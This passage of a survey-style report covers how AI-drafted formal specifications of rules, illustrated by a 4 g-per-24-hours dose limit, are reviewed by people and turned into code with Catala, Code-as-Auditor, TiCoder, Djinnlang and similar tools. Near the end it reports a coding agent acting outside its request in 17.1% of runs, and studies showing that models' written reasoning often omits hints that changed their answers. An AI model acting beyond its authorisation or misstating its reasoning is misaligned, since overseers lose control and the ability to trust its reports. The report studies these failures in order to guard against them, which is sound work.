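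None of these checks compares the specification with its source. The solver can show that the rules are consistent and give one answer for every request, but not that they match what the guideline meant. A version of the dose rule with a calendar-day limit would pass, and so would one with a limit of 5 g.

### Catala and code that lawyers can read

A specification in a domain language can also be the program that runs. Statutes tend to give a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes after many pages, and the language Catala follows that order. The author copies a paragraph of the law into the file and writes the corresponding code directly below it.

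Section 121 of the US tax code lets home sellers exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax, and a later paragraph raises this limit to $500,000 for some married couples. In Catala, the author marks the higher limit as an exception to the lower one. Without that mark, both limits would apply to a qualifying couple and the program would stop with an error.

This layout helps readers find omissions, which provenance links cannot reveal. The file contains every paragraph of the law, so a reader can see when one has no code beneath it. It is still easy to leave out a condition when coding a paragraph.

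Writing the rules out this carefully can expose errors in other implementations. Merigoux and colleagues wrote the French family benefits rules in Catala and compared the result with the source code of the official online simulator. The simulator had left out a provision exempting one-child families in overseas territories from the income cap, an error its maintainers then fixed.

The work is slow, though. Merigoux (2022) reports that 106 pages of housing benefits legislation became a 285-page document of law and code. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing it together, and the project took another 120 hours of legal research and other programming.

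Whether lawyers can check the result is less certain. Merigoux and colleagues planted a bug in Catala code for part of Section 121, replacing a "≤" with a "≥", and showed the code to 18 French law students who had never programmed. After reading the code and asking its designers questions for 15 minutes, seven students said they could certify that it did exactly what the law says. Only two of those seven had spotted the bug.

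The researchers found this very encouraging for students who had received a two-hour introduction and were working with unfamiliar foreign law. An auditor would be more concerned about the other five students, who were willing to certify code containing a reversed comparison.

Language models can already write much of the code. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which 88.8% of the Catala that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the figure covers only syntax. Inria, the French institute that develops Catala, still describes it on the *catala* package page as a research project with an unstable compiler.

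### Code-as-Auditor's three-part template

Catala programs calculate amounts, but many regulations mainly set out what people must do. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) used a model to turn each provision of such a regulation into code with three separate parts. The applicability condition determines whether the provision covers the case. The compliance condition determines whether the organisation did what the provision requires. The effect records how the provision changes other provisions, for example by creating an exception.

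The system reports a violation only when a provision applies and the organisation has not complied with it. If a privacy law requires consent except in certain circumstances, a rule that checks only for consent will wrongly flag the exceptions. The template would also suit the dose rule. The 24-hour limit would apply to any patient taking the drug, and a total of 4 g or less would comply. A provision on liver disease would replace 4 g with a lower figure.

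GPT-5 wrote the code, and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions in the code about the facts of each case. Kim, Kwack and colleagues measured the results by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a system misses violations or reports false ones. Code-as-Auditor scored 90.7 on the EU's AI Act (the best competing method scored 87.6), 61.2 on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (57.8) and 55.3 on South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (43.0).

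Removing the template lowered the score most for the Korean law, which has the most cross-references per article. The score fell by about 31 points there, compared with less than 2 for the AI Act. Separating the parts of a rule therefore seems most useful when provisions depend heavily on one another.

Even with the template, the system is far too unreliable to act as an auditor. It found 80% of the violations in the Korean cases, but its F1 score implies that more than half of the violations it reported were false alarms. The scores also don't measure the quality of the code alone, because the small model may have misread the facts and was working from case summaries that GPT-5 wrote.

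Code-as-Auditor does try to compare its code with the source provision. A model scores each draft, partly on whether it captures the legal logic, and sends it back for revision. Ten rounds worked best, and at 14 the F1 score for the Korean law was 16.3 points lower than at ten. Kim, Kwack and colleagues acknowledge that this process can certify that a procedure is well formed but "not that the encoding preserves the meaning of the statutory text".

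### Whether the approved view matches what runs

If the reviewer can't read the formal version, one solution is to provide a second version in English. NormCode, a language for planning multi-step AI work, does this. According to Guan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *NormCode*, an author drafts a plan in near-ordinary language and a compiler turns it into a formal version. The compiler then produces an English account for experts who don't know the notation. Developers can view the two versions side by side, and the system runs files derived from the formal one.

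One of Guan and colleagues' examples suggests that information can be lost between the formal and English versions of a NormCode plan, although they write that these formats "are not translations" but the same plan at different levels of explicitness, with no information lost. NormCode can combine several inputs either by keeping a label on each item or by merging everything into a list without labels. The formal version of the example specifies the unlabelled list, but the English says only that the result comes from "collecting the following steps together", which describes both operations equally well. The difference would be serious if the inputs were the dose records of two patients.

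NormCode can convert its executable files back into the formal notation, but Guan and colleagues describe no way to convert the English account back, so reviewers can't use such a conversion to test whether the English is complete. Guan and colleagues also have not yet studied how well experts review plans in this form.

Approval of the English covers the formal version only if formal specifications with different meanings always produce different English text. A fixed program can meet this condition if it has distinct wording for every construct, and engineers can test the program. A language model that writes a new summary each time offers no such assurance. Given the calendar-day formula, it might well write "no more than 4 g in 24 hours", because people normally phrase such limits that way. The pharmacist would see that this sentence matches the guideline and approve the wrong formula.

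Approving the English first and having a model translate it into logic leaves the same gap, because nobody has reviewed the logic.

Catala largely avoids this problem because the lawyer reads the text that the computer executes. The compiler still has to preserve the meaning of that text. Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the most delicate step of the translation is correct. The working compiler contains a separate version of that step, about 100 lines long, which they compared with the proved version by reading the two side by side. The proof does not cover some features of the language.

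Example cases can help with any of these forms. A team can run the executable version on a few dosing histories and show the pharmacist the results. If the results show that a nurse may give another gram at midnight to a patient who has had 4 g since 08:00, a pharmacist who expected a refusal has found the calendar-day error without reading a formula. But somebody has to choose that case. A tool that picks cases from the specification's own conditions may never try it, because under a calendar-day rule the midnight dose is the first of a new day.

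## Human review: how well people catch errors in a specification

A pharmacist can compare the dose rule's specification with the guideline and still miss that "24 hours" has become "calendar day". The NICE experiment can't show how often this happens, because it used the clinicians' own verdicts on the rules as the correct answers. Better measurements come from experiments in which the researchers already knew where the errors were.

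### Reading formal logic

Researchers often claim that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, which describes how things may change over time. None had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

Sixty-two adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, took part in the experiment. Each participant saw maps for a simple game of capture the flag and rules for the blue team's moves, then had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow them. Each person judged 30 cases and earned a bonus for correct answers.

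The average score was 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three answers. People did fairly well when the rules guaranteed a win, but were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people found one winning plan and stopped looking. A reviewer of the dose rule could likewise stop after finding one case that works. If a patient takes a gram at 06:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 and asks for another at 22:00, the calendar-day version correctly refuses, and the mistake shows only when the doses run past midnight.

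Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (correlation 0.28). But they were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. An auditor should therefore treat a reviewer's stated confidence as weak evidence that the review is correct.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

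The 45% is not an estimate of how many errors a pharmacist would catch, because working out everything that a set of rules permits is harder than comparing a sentence with a guideline, and the pharmacist knows the subject. The tendency to approve is more worrying, since Siu and colleagues saw signs of it again when they reanalysed data from an earlier study of a related logic.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people translate between English and linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The participants were two groups of students, of 57 and 11 people, who had taken a course covering the logic, and 29 researchers who had used it before. When translating formulas into English, the two student groups got 23% and 24% of their answers wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Translating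 English into formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for both student groups and 28% for the researchers.

People commonly read "always" into a formula that did not contain it. Without that word, a formula applies only to the first moment. A dose rule written this way would enforce the 4-hour gap only after a dose given at the moment of admission, but a reader could easily take it for the full rule. People also misread "until". In this logic, "withhold the drug until the blood result arrives" also requires the result to arrive eventually, which about half of the larger student group missed.

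The higher error rate for writing also applies when a reviewer corrects a formula. The correction may well be wrong too, so somebody else should check it.

### Inspecting requirements

Software teams have inspected requirements documents for decades, and in the 1990s researchers ran controlled experiments to find the best way of reading them. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili first ran an experiment with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* then repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

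Teams of three looked for faults in two specifications, one for a water-level monitor (24 pages, 42 known faults) and one for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults). The known faults were all either left over from the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted them. Some reviewers read however they liked, and some used a checklist. Others followed a "scenario", a set of steps for finding one class of fault, with each member of the team looking for a different class.

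Reviewers who read with scenarios found a larger share of the faults than those who used checklists or read without guidance. Checklists were no better than unguided reading. Team meetings did not help either, because the new faults found there were offset by faults that someone had found alone and never reported. Professionals and students showed the same pattern.

An independent replication, *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997), found no advantage for scenarios, but it too found that meetings did not improve error detection.

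The finding about meetings is the safer one to act on. Each reviewer should submit a written list of objections to the specification before any discussion, and the team should keep every item until someone has dealt with it. Giving reviewers separate jobs is still worth trying, although the evidence for it is mixed and a second reviewer no longer checks each clause. For the dose rule, one pharmacist might check only units and time periods while another looks for exceptions in the guideline that the specification leaves out.

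### When the reviewer trusts the machine

The older experiments used documents written by people. A model's specification usually reads well even when it is wrong, and the reviewer may also have a model to help.

Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, tested whether ChatGPT helps people find flaws in requirements. In their study, 34 computer engineering students each inspected requirements for two video games, one with ChatGPT and one without. Each document had about 40 requirements, and about half of these contained a flaw such as vague wording or a contradiction. The researchers had planted many of the flaws.

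Students' detection scores, which fall for both missed flaws and false alarms, were about 8% higher without ChatGPT, but the difference is uncertain because the ranges of plausible values for the two conditions overlap. Using ChatGPT saved no significant time. Students who began without it improved by about 12% between the two sessions, compared with 7% for those who began with it. Broccia and colleagues suggest that students relied on the model for part of the inspection instead of reading closely. The participants were novices using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so an experienced pharmacist with a current model might do better.

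The effort of objecting also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval screens have this imbalance, requiring one click to accept a clause but a written explanation to reject it. Asking for a short reason in both cases would reduce the temptation to accept.

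*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research on why people rely too much on automated advice. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's output is easier than doing the task. This suggests that a provenance link to one guideline sentence is more useful than a page of the model's reasoning. People also rely less on the advice if they have to decide before seeing it. A pharmacist could read "no more than 4 g in 24 hours", write down whether the limit resets at midnight, and only then open the model's clause.

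### Translating the specification back into English

When a model describes a formula in English for the pharmacist, it may use the usual wording even if the formula contains a calendar-day error, so the description would not reveal the error. This is more likely if the model has just read the guideline.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by hiding the requirement from the model that writes the description. A second model then compares the description with the requirement. In one example, a function was supposed to remove the first item from a list. The first model, working only from the formal specification, described the result as all the items except the last. The second model could spot the mistake by comparing two English sentences.

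The test of the two-step method used 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four formal languages. Some pairs contained deliberate errors, and about a third had harmless rewordings so that a model could not succeed just by noticing edits. The score was the average of the share of correct pairs accepted and the share of faulty pairs rejected. The two-step method scored between 87.9 and 93.1 across the languages. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6 and 84.0, or between 83.0 and 88.9 when given the same advice about harmless rewordings and likely errors. Letting the first model see the requirement lowered the two-step score by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

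Most of the two-step method's improvement came from fewer false alarms. It caught 88.4% of the faulty statements in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, while the single model with the extra advice caught 95.9%. A hospital would probably accept more false alarms to miss fewer errors, so it might run both. When the second model also saw the formal text, the two-step method had almost no benefit with the strongest model.

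A model made the comparisons in all of these tests. The evidence for human readers is weaker, since the English versions in Siu and colleagues' experiment produced no significant gain. Those versions translated the logic symbol by symbol, and a freer description might be easier to follow.

Some systems also turn the English back into a formula and check whether it matches the original. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) treats a match as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a calendar-day formula for the dose rule might become "no more than 4 g per calendar day" in English and then turn back into exactly the same formula. The formulas match even though the rule is wrong, so someone has to compare the English with the guideline to catch the mistake.

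### Showing concrete cases

A reviewer can also judge examples instead of rules. TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft and its academic partners, generates several candidate programs from one request. It then looks for test cases on which the programs give different results and prompts the user to pick the correct result.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, ran a study with 15 programmers. Each programmer had three tasks, and each task came with five programs, only one of which was correct. In one condition, participants looked through all five programs. In another, they first saw two test cases with proposed outputs and said whether each output was right, and the tool removed any program that conflicted with their answers. In the third, they supplied the outputs themselves.

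| What participants did before choosing a program | Average correctness | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 45 |
| Judged proposed outputs | 0.84 | 28 |
| Supplied the outputs | 0.64 | 30 |

For correctness, only the improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 was statistically significant. Both kinds of test case lowered reported workload, and neither took significantly more time. The experiment was small, and Fakhoury and colleagues chose test cases that would eliminate one or two wrong programs if the participant answered correctly. A real tool may not find cases this useful.

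One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Every participant correctly accepted 0 as the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 when the tool proposed it. When the participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. Participants may therefore have scored highly on judging proposed outputs partly because the tool suggested the right answer.

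The dose rule avoids part of this problem because its only possible answers are "allow" and "refuse". The pharmacist can answer before seeing what the specification does, without doing any complicated calculation.

TiCoder's way of choosing cases can also find the midnight test without a person having to think of it. It groups the candidates by the answer they give to a case, then scores the case by dividing the size of the smaller group by that of the larger. Suppose that five extractions of the dose rule produce three rolling limits and two calendar-day limits, and a patient who has had a gram at 08:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00 asks for another at midnight. Three candidates refuse and two allow it, so the case scores 2/3. If the patient asks at 21:00, all five refuse because of the 4-hour gap, and the case scores 0. The tool would therefore show the pharmacist the midnight case first. If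 all five candidates had used the calendar day, the midnight case would also have scored 0, and the tool would have had no basis for choosing it.

TiCoder removes every program that contradicts the user's answer, so a mistaken answer removes the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting people skip cases they are unsure about. In a hospital, the skipped cases would be a useful list of questions for whoever maintains the guideline.

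### Comparing two extractions

Running the extraction twice and comparing the results can show the reviewer which clauses most need attention. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further by having the model write each specification in two specially constructed formal languages. Both languages can express the same rules but divide them up differently, so the model can't just copy the structure of its first answer. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing.

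They tested this on two sets of programming exercises, counting a specification as correct if it allowed the right outputs and rejected those of faulty programs. With the best-performing model on the easier set, 81% of the accepted specifications were correct, compared with 49% when the model wrote specifications directly. Some accepted specifications were still wrong, partly because two extractions can contain the same error.

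The method also leaves most exercises undecided. Averaged over the models, it accepted a specification for only 30% of the easier exercises and 9% of the harder ones. The round-trip method accepted one for 65% of the easier exercises, but the initial attempts had included a correct specification for only 39%. Dai and colleagues conclude that the round-trip method must have accepted wrong specifications for many exercises.

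Disagreements between answers in the two languages may be more useful to a human reviewer than agreements. One exercise asked whether a word or any rotation of it appears inside another word, but did not say what to do if the second word is empty. In one language, eight of the model's ten valid answers treated this case as false, while in the other, all ten treated it as true. Each set of answers looked settled on its own, and only the comparison showed that somebody had to decide how to handle an empty second word.

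### Planting errors to measure the reviewer

A team can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some in the specification. Before the review, someone changes a few clauses and keeps a sealed list of the changes. Afterwards, the team counts how many the reviewer found and restores the original clauses. Merigoux and colleagues did this on a small scale by changing one comparison in the Catala code they showed to law students. Auditors can use the same method to test a whole pipeline.

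The planted errors need to resemble real ones. Almost any reviewer would catch a change from 4 g to 400 g, so changing "any 24 hours" to "each day" would be a fairer test. Some errors should be omissions, such as a deleted exception for patients with liver disease. It would also help to include harmless rewordings, as Amster and colleagues did, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to every slightly odd sentence would get a perfect score.

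Planting only a few errors in a specification gives a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 7 out of 10, the best estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Even with 28 out of 40, it runs from a little over 50% to a little over 80%. A team that reviews specifications regularly could combine results from several documents to get a more precise estimate.

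An evaluation of human review should measure the share of wrong clauses that reviewers catch, because overall accuracy can be misleading. If 5% of clauses are wrong, a reviewer who approves every clause without reading it has 95% accuracy.

### How many wrong clauses remain

As a hypothetical example, suppose a specification has 200 clauses and 10 of them (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors finds 7 and misses 3. A second reviewer who catches 70% of the remaining errors finds about 2, leaving about 1.

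If a share e of N clauses is wrong and each of k reviewers catches a share c of the errors, the expected number of wrong clauses left is N × e × (1 − c)^k. This number can be falsely reassuring, so the table also gives the chance that at least one wrong clause remains.

| Reviewers | Wrong clauses left on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% |
| One | 3 | 97% |
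| Two | 0.9 | 61% |
| Three | 0.27 | 24% |

All of this assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that if one misses an error, the next is no more likely to miss it. That is probably false even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that 6 of the 10 errors are easy, with a 95% chance of being caught, and 4 are hard, with a 32.5% chance. Each reviewer still catches 70% on average, but two reviewers now leave about 1.8 errors instead of 0.9, nearly all of them hard.

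A second check of a different kind may therefore help more than a second reader. *AuXSpec* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It checked 300 programming problems with formal specifications, both by human review and by trying to prove mathematical statements about them. One method or the other found specification errors in 14 problems, but both found them in only 3. For a clinical specification, the second check might be a set of dosing cases worked out by someone who has read the guideline but not the specification.

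The calculation also leaves out requirements missing from the specification. Two reviewers can catch every error in the 200 clauses and still not notice that a required clause is missing.

### Is a specification easier to review than code?

A specification is often shorter than code, and it can use the expert's own terms. A pharmacist who can't read a program can still object to "calendar day" in a specification. Code is hard to review even for programmers, who averaged only 0.40 in Fakhoury and colleagues' experiment when they had just the code to go on.

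That result can't be compared with Siu and colleagues' 45%, because the tasks were completely different. None of these experiments gave similar reviewers the same errors in a specification and in code, which is what researchers would need to do to learn where people catch more of them. The case for specifications therefore depends mostly on who can take part in the review, and much less on any measured advantage in catching errors.

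A specification is not guaranteed to be shorter than the code either. Böckeler would rather have reviewed code than the many files Spec Kit generated, and Catala's version of the French housing rules was much longer than the law. A formal specification may be short, but the experiments with temporal logic suggest that even trained readers will misread some of it.

Omissions are hard to find in both code and prose specifications. Code has a small advantage because people can run it and may notice that something they expected doesn't happen. With a prose specification, the reviewer has to notice the omission while reading.

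Approval may also become routine. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer sees 19 correct clauses for every wrong one, and a better model would make errors rarer still. After approving hundreds of correct clauses, the reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be correct and may read it less carefully. Planted errors would help here too, by giving the reviewer something to find and showing the team when the reviewer's attention slips.

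## Generating code from the approved specification

Once the pharmacist has signed the dose rule's specification, the generator should receive that text and no other description of what the software should do. That excludes the guideline, the earlier drafts and the conversation in which a model chose its interpretation of the guideline. If the generator receives any of these, the code may follow an interpretation that nobody reviewed instead of the specification the pharmacist signed.

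### What the generator may see

Suppose the model first wrote "per calendar day", and the pharmacist changed this to "in any 24-hour period" before signing. If the model then generates the code in the same session, its context still contains the rejected wording and its reasons for choosing it. The code may therefore reset the count at midnight, which the approved text rules out.

A generator that reads the guideline can cause problems even when it improves the code. If the specification leaves out a lower limit for patients with liver disease, the generator might find that limit in the guideline's appendix and add it to the code. Patients would be safer for the moment, but nobody would have reviewed how the program decides who has liver disease. The limit could also disappear the next time someone regenerates the code, and nothing in the specification would show that it was missing.

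Keeping the guideline from the generator removes a chance of catching mistakes. A team can restore it by having another model compare the guideline with the specification before the pharmacist signs. After that, the generator needs a way to stop and report gaps. If the specification doesn't cover half doses, the generator should return the question so the pharmacist can answer it in a new approved version.

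In practice, isolation means starting a new session that can open only the approved specification and technical material such as coding standards. The pipeline can store a hash (a short code that changes if the file changes) of each file it passes to the model, so an auditor can later confirm what the model received. Telling the model to ignore a guideline it can access is a much weaker safeguard, because nobody can confirm that the model ignored it.

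Test results can pass information from the guideline to the generator, bypassing the approved specification. Suppose the specification wrongly uses a calendar day, and a tester who has read the guideline writes a test that requires the program to refuse a dose at midnight. The test fails, and the pipeline reports the failure to the generator, which changes the code until the test passes. The program now handles midnight correctly but contradicts the approved specification, and the pharmacist never learns that the specification is wrong. The pipeline should send any test that conflicts with the specification to the pharmacist instead of the generator.

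An agent that can edit files may change things the specification doesn't cover. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a pilot in which Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 on 76 pairs of harmless tasks. The agent never acted outside the request when the prompt ended with a statement of what it was and wasn't authorised to do, but did so in 17.1% of runs without that statement. The pipeline should therefore give the generator both the specification and a list of the files it may change, and block changes to any other files.

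No pipeline can withhold what the model learned in training. For a real drug, the training data probably included the guideline or something like it, so the model may fill a gap in the specification with the usual dose. A team can test for this by changing the limit in a copy of the specification from 4 g to 3 g and generating the code again. If the new program still allows 4 g, the number didn't come from the specification.

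### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

The generator's own account of which clause each line of code came from may be inaccurate, though it would be easier to get. Models readily add comments of this kind, and many also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can differ from what determined the answer.

Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

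Later that year, the evaluation group METR ran a similar experiment with hints that took several steps to use, and the models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hint. The two results are compatible, because a model will usually reveal information it has to work through in writing but may not reveal information it can use without writing out any steps. Both experiments used 2025 models, so the percentages may differ for current ones.

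Choosing between a rolling limit and a calendar-day limit takes very little work. A generator could take its interpretation from the guideline and still cite the approved clause in a comment. Changing the limit to 3 g and checking whether the code changes gives better evidence of which text the generator used than the comment does. Anthropic's tests with hints likewise changed the model's input and measured whether its output changed.

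### Three routes from specification to code

The generator can be conventional software, a model whose code the team tests, or a model that must also supply a proof.

| Route | How the code comes about | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed translator or template | Conventional software converts each entry in the same way every time | The translator or template |
| Model with tests | A model writes the code, and the team runs it on a set of cases | The choice of cases, the expected answers, and the code's behaviour in all other cases |
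| Model with proof | A model writes code and a proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects them | The proof checker, the software that turns the specification into statements to prove, and anything the specification leaves open |

Isolation matters most when a model writes the code and tests check it. The tests cover only some cases, so in the rest the program's behaviour depends on how the model understood the task. A fixed translator needs no isolation because it works only from the specification. A proof can also make isolation less important if the specification allows only one answer to every request, because even a model that has seen the guideline can't then change an answer without failing the proof.

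For the dose rule, a fixed translator could read the four-line data file with the dose, the gap, the limit and the period. Engineers would write the dose-counting code once, and each drug's data file would supply the numbers. If that code treated `period_h: 24` as a calendar day, the error would affect every drug, but one correction would fix it for all of them.

### Compiled AI: templates around a small piece of tested code

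Many rules don't fit entirely into a template. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for office and healthcare workflows that uses templates for most of the program and has a model write the rest. A person describes the workflow in a structured text file. The system selects a template that engineers have already tested, along with ready-made modules for jobs such as database access, and adds any privacy rules that apply. The model then writes the business logic as a function of about 20 to 50 lines.

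The assembled program goes through four checks in sequence. The first scans for security faults, and the second checks syntax and data types. The third runs the program in a closed environment to see whether it finishes and returns output of the right form. The fourth compares its output with known correct answers. If the program fails, the model is given the error message and tries again.

Trooskens and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on 400 tasks in which a program had to choose the right function and fill in its inputs, and 384 (96%) succeeded. All 16 failures had passed the syntax and execution stages, and only the comparison with correct answers exposed them. The successful programs gave the same output every time they ran on the same input, while a model called afresh for each request did so 95% of the time. With these programs, an auditor can rerun an old case and expect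 the same result.

Trooskens and colleagues also report that the programs that passed all four stages were 100% reliable, which seems to mean only that they gave the right answers on the cases used to accept them. The security stage caught 15 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs and raised no false alarms on 20 safe ones.

An example in the article shows how code can look sensible but depart from its specification. The workflow decides whether an insurer will cover a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and obesity. It approves patients who have type 2 diabetes, and patients who have a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and for whom the required earlier treatments have failed. A model reads these facts from the patient's chart, and the specification requires a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100.

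The printed code has no such check. Instead, it requires the patient's A1C, a measure of blood sugar, to be between 3 and 20, a range that appears nowhere in the specification. The decision doesn't use A1C. If the model misread a BMI of 27.5 as 275, the specified check would catch the error, but the printed code could approve a patient who doesn't qualify. The listing may be a simplified illustration rather than real output from the system. Even so, test cases would reveal the mismatch only if one of them contained an impossible BMI.

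### Djinnlang: code that must come with a proof

*Djinnlang* goes further by requiring a proof that covers every valid input. It also adds a condition that program proofs don't normally include, which is that the specification must allow exactly one output for each input. If pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and q(x, o) means that the specification accepts output o for input x, the model has to prove both of these statements:

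```
At most one output:   ∀x, o₁, o₂:  pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂)  ⇒  o₁ = o₂
At least one output:  ∀x:          pre(x)  ⇒  ∃o: q(x, o)
```

Here ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies" and ∃ means "there is".

The dose rule written as two EARS sentences would fail the first condition. The sentences give two situations in which the system must refuse a dose, but they never require it to allow one. Neither situation applies to a patient's first dose, so "allow" and "refuse" both satisfy the specification, and a program that refuses every dose would pass an ordinary proof. Adding "otherwise, the system SHALL allow the dose" leaves one answer for each request, and that program then fails.

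The process has four steps:

1. Conventional software translates the specification into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It also lists every statement that needs a proof and leaves blanks for the code and the proofs.
2. A coding agent fills in the blanks, runs the checks, reads the errors and tries again.
3. Each time the checks run, the software translates the specification afresh, so the agent can't pass by altering the translated copy. It also confirms that every required statement is still there word for word, and rejects commands that would make Dafny accept something without proof.
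4. Dafny checks the proofs, and its compiler turns the code into a working program if they all pass.

The designers tested this on a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. The three specifications came to 317 lines and led to 256 statements to prove. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each proved all of them. Language models drafted the specifications and the designers checked them, so the test doesn't show how easily people can write specifications in the language.

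GPT-6 Astra needed 33 minutes and about $47 for the three programs, including one attempt to make them faster, while Claude Fable 5.1 needed about 21 hours and $1,026. Claude's programs generally ran much faster. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, its final version took 0.13 seconds, compared with 47.8 seconds for GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra's first compressor ran out of stack memory and crashed on a 4 MB text file, even though it had passed every proof. The proofs constrained the program's output but not its running time or memory use. A hospital would have to test separately whether the dose check responds quickly enough and keeps running under load.

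Some proofs fail because the specification is wrong. Djinnlang's designers wrote most of its translator in Djinnlang itself. While drafting the translator's 4,088-line specification, they found four mistakes because a required proof was impossible. They recommend stating the same requirement in several ways to expose contradictions. For the dose rule, the pharmacist could add that nobody may receive a fifth dose less than 24 hours after the first. A specification that counts doses by calendar day breaks that rule at midnight, so no program could satisfy both. This works only if the person who writes the second statement doesn't share the misreading.

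The agent may also find neither a proof nor a counterexample. The team then can't tell whether the specification is impossible to satisfy, the proof is just difficult, or the model is too weak. This didn't happen with any of the programs the designers tried, but it would leave a hospital with no program and little idea of what to change.

People have to trust the translator, Dafny and the solver it relies on, as well as the unproved code that connects the program to the outside world. In a prescribing system, that would include the code that fetches the patient's dose records.

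### When a model still reads the patient's record

The dose rule depends on accurate dose records, but hospitals often keep the details in free text, which conventional software reads poorly. When Trooskens and colleagues tested their approach on 5,680 invoices, fixed text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. A version that called a model for the extraction step got 80.0% right, the same as giving the whole job to a model. A team may therefore keep a model in the running system even after fixing all the rules.

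In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (October 2026), Lu, Guo and colleagues studied this arrangement with clinical guidelines, mostly for cancer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped turn each guideline into executable rules. The researchers checked the rules with structural audits and example cases, reviewed the code themselves, and froze it before the evaluation.

When the system receives a patient's record, a smaller model extracts the facts the rules use and selects a value for each from a fixed list. The frozen rules then calculate anything that follows from those facts, such as the stage of a cancer, and determine which part of the guideline applies. Finally, the model writes a treatment plan within the options the rules allow.

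Lu and colleagues tested the rules separately from the reading of records by running the rules and a prompted model on the same patient facts and the correct cancer stage. The output in each case was one of nine treatment scenarios for lung cancer. They compared it with the scenario implied by the clinicians' plan, and repeated the test with more help in the prompt each time.

| What chose the scenario | Exact agreement with the clinicians' plans |
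|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model that also had the guideline's rules for choosing | 59.5% |
| The same, with written reasoning | 58.3% |
| The same, with nine worked examples as well | 35.4% |
| Frozen rules | 79.9% |

The frozen rules did much better than any of the prompts at choosing the exact scenario. When Lu and colleagues counted only whether the choice fell in the right broad group, the model with written reasoning matched the rules at 94.2%. The models given the prompts had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a leading model might follow the guideline more accurately. The clinicians' plans are also an imperfect standard, because a keyword program extracted the scenarios from them and no independent doctor judged which scenario was right.

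The same rules were much less accurate with poorer inputs. Their choices matched the clinicians' plans exactly in 67.0% of cases when the full system supplied the patient facts and worked out the stage, but in only 24.7% when the inputs were a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the model. Even the full system got the detailed cancer stage exactly right in at most 31.9% of cases.

This reading of records is a second extraction, and the approved specification doesn't cover its results. A nurse might write "took two before coming in, around lunch". A model has to infer what "two" refers to, how many grams that was and when the patient took them. If it records 1 g and the patient took 2 g, the program may allow an overdose. The pharmacist reviewed the extraction from the guideline once, but the extraction from records happens for every patient, and usually nobody approves it.

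The specification can still limit what the model does. It can list the facts to extract and the permitted values, including "unknown", and require a nurse to confirm any dose the model found in free text. Checks on the form of the answer will catch a missing amount or a dose of 400 g but not a plausible wrong value, as Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge. The team therefore needs to measure how often the model misreads records, separately from testing the rules.

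### Does specifying first improve the code?

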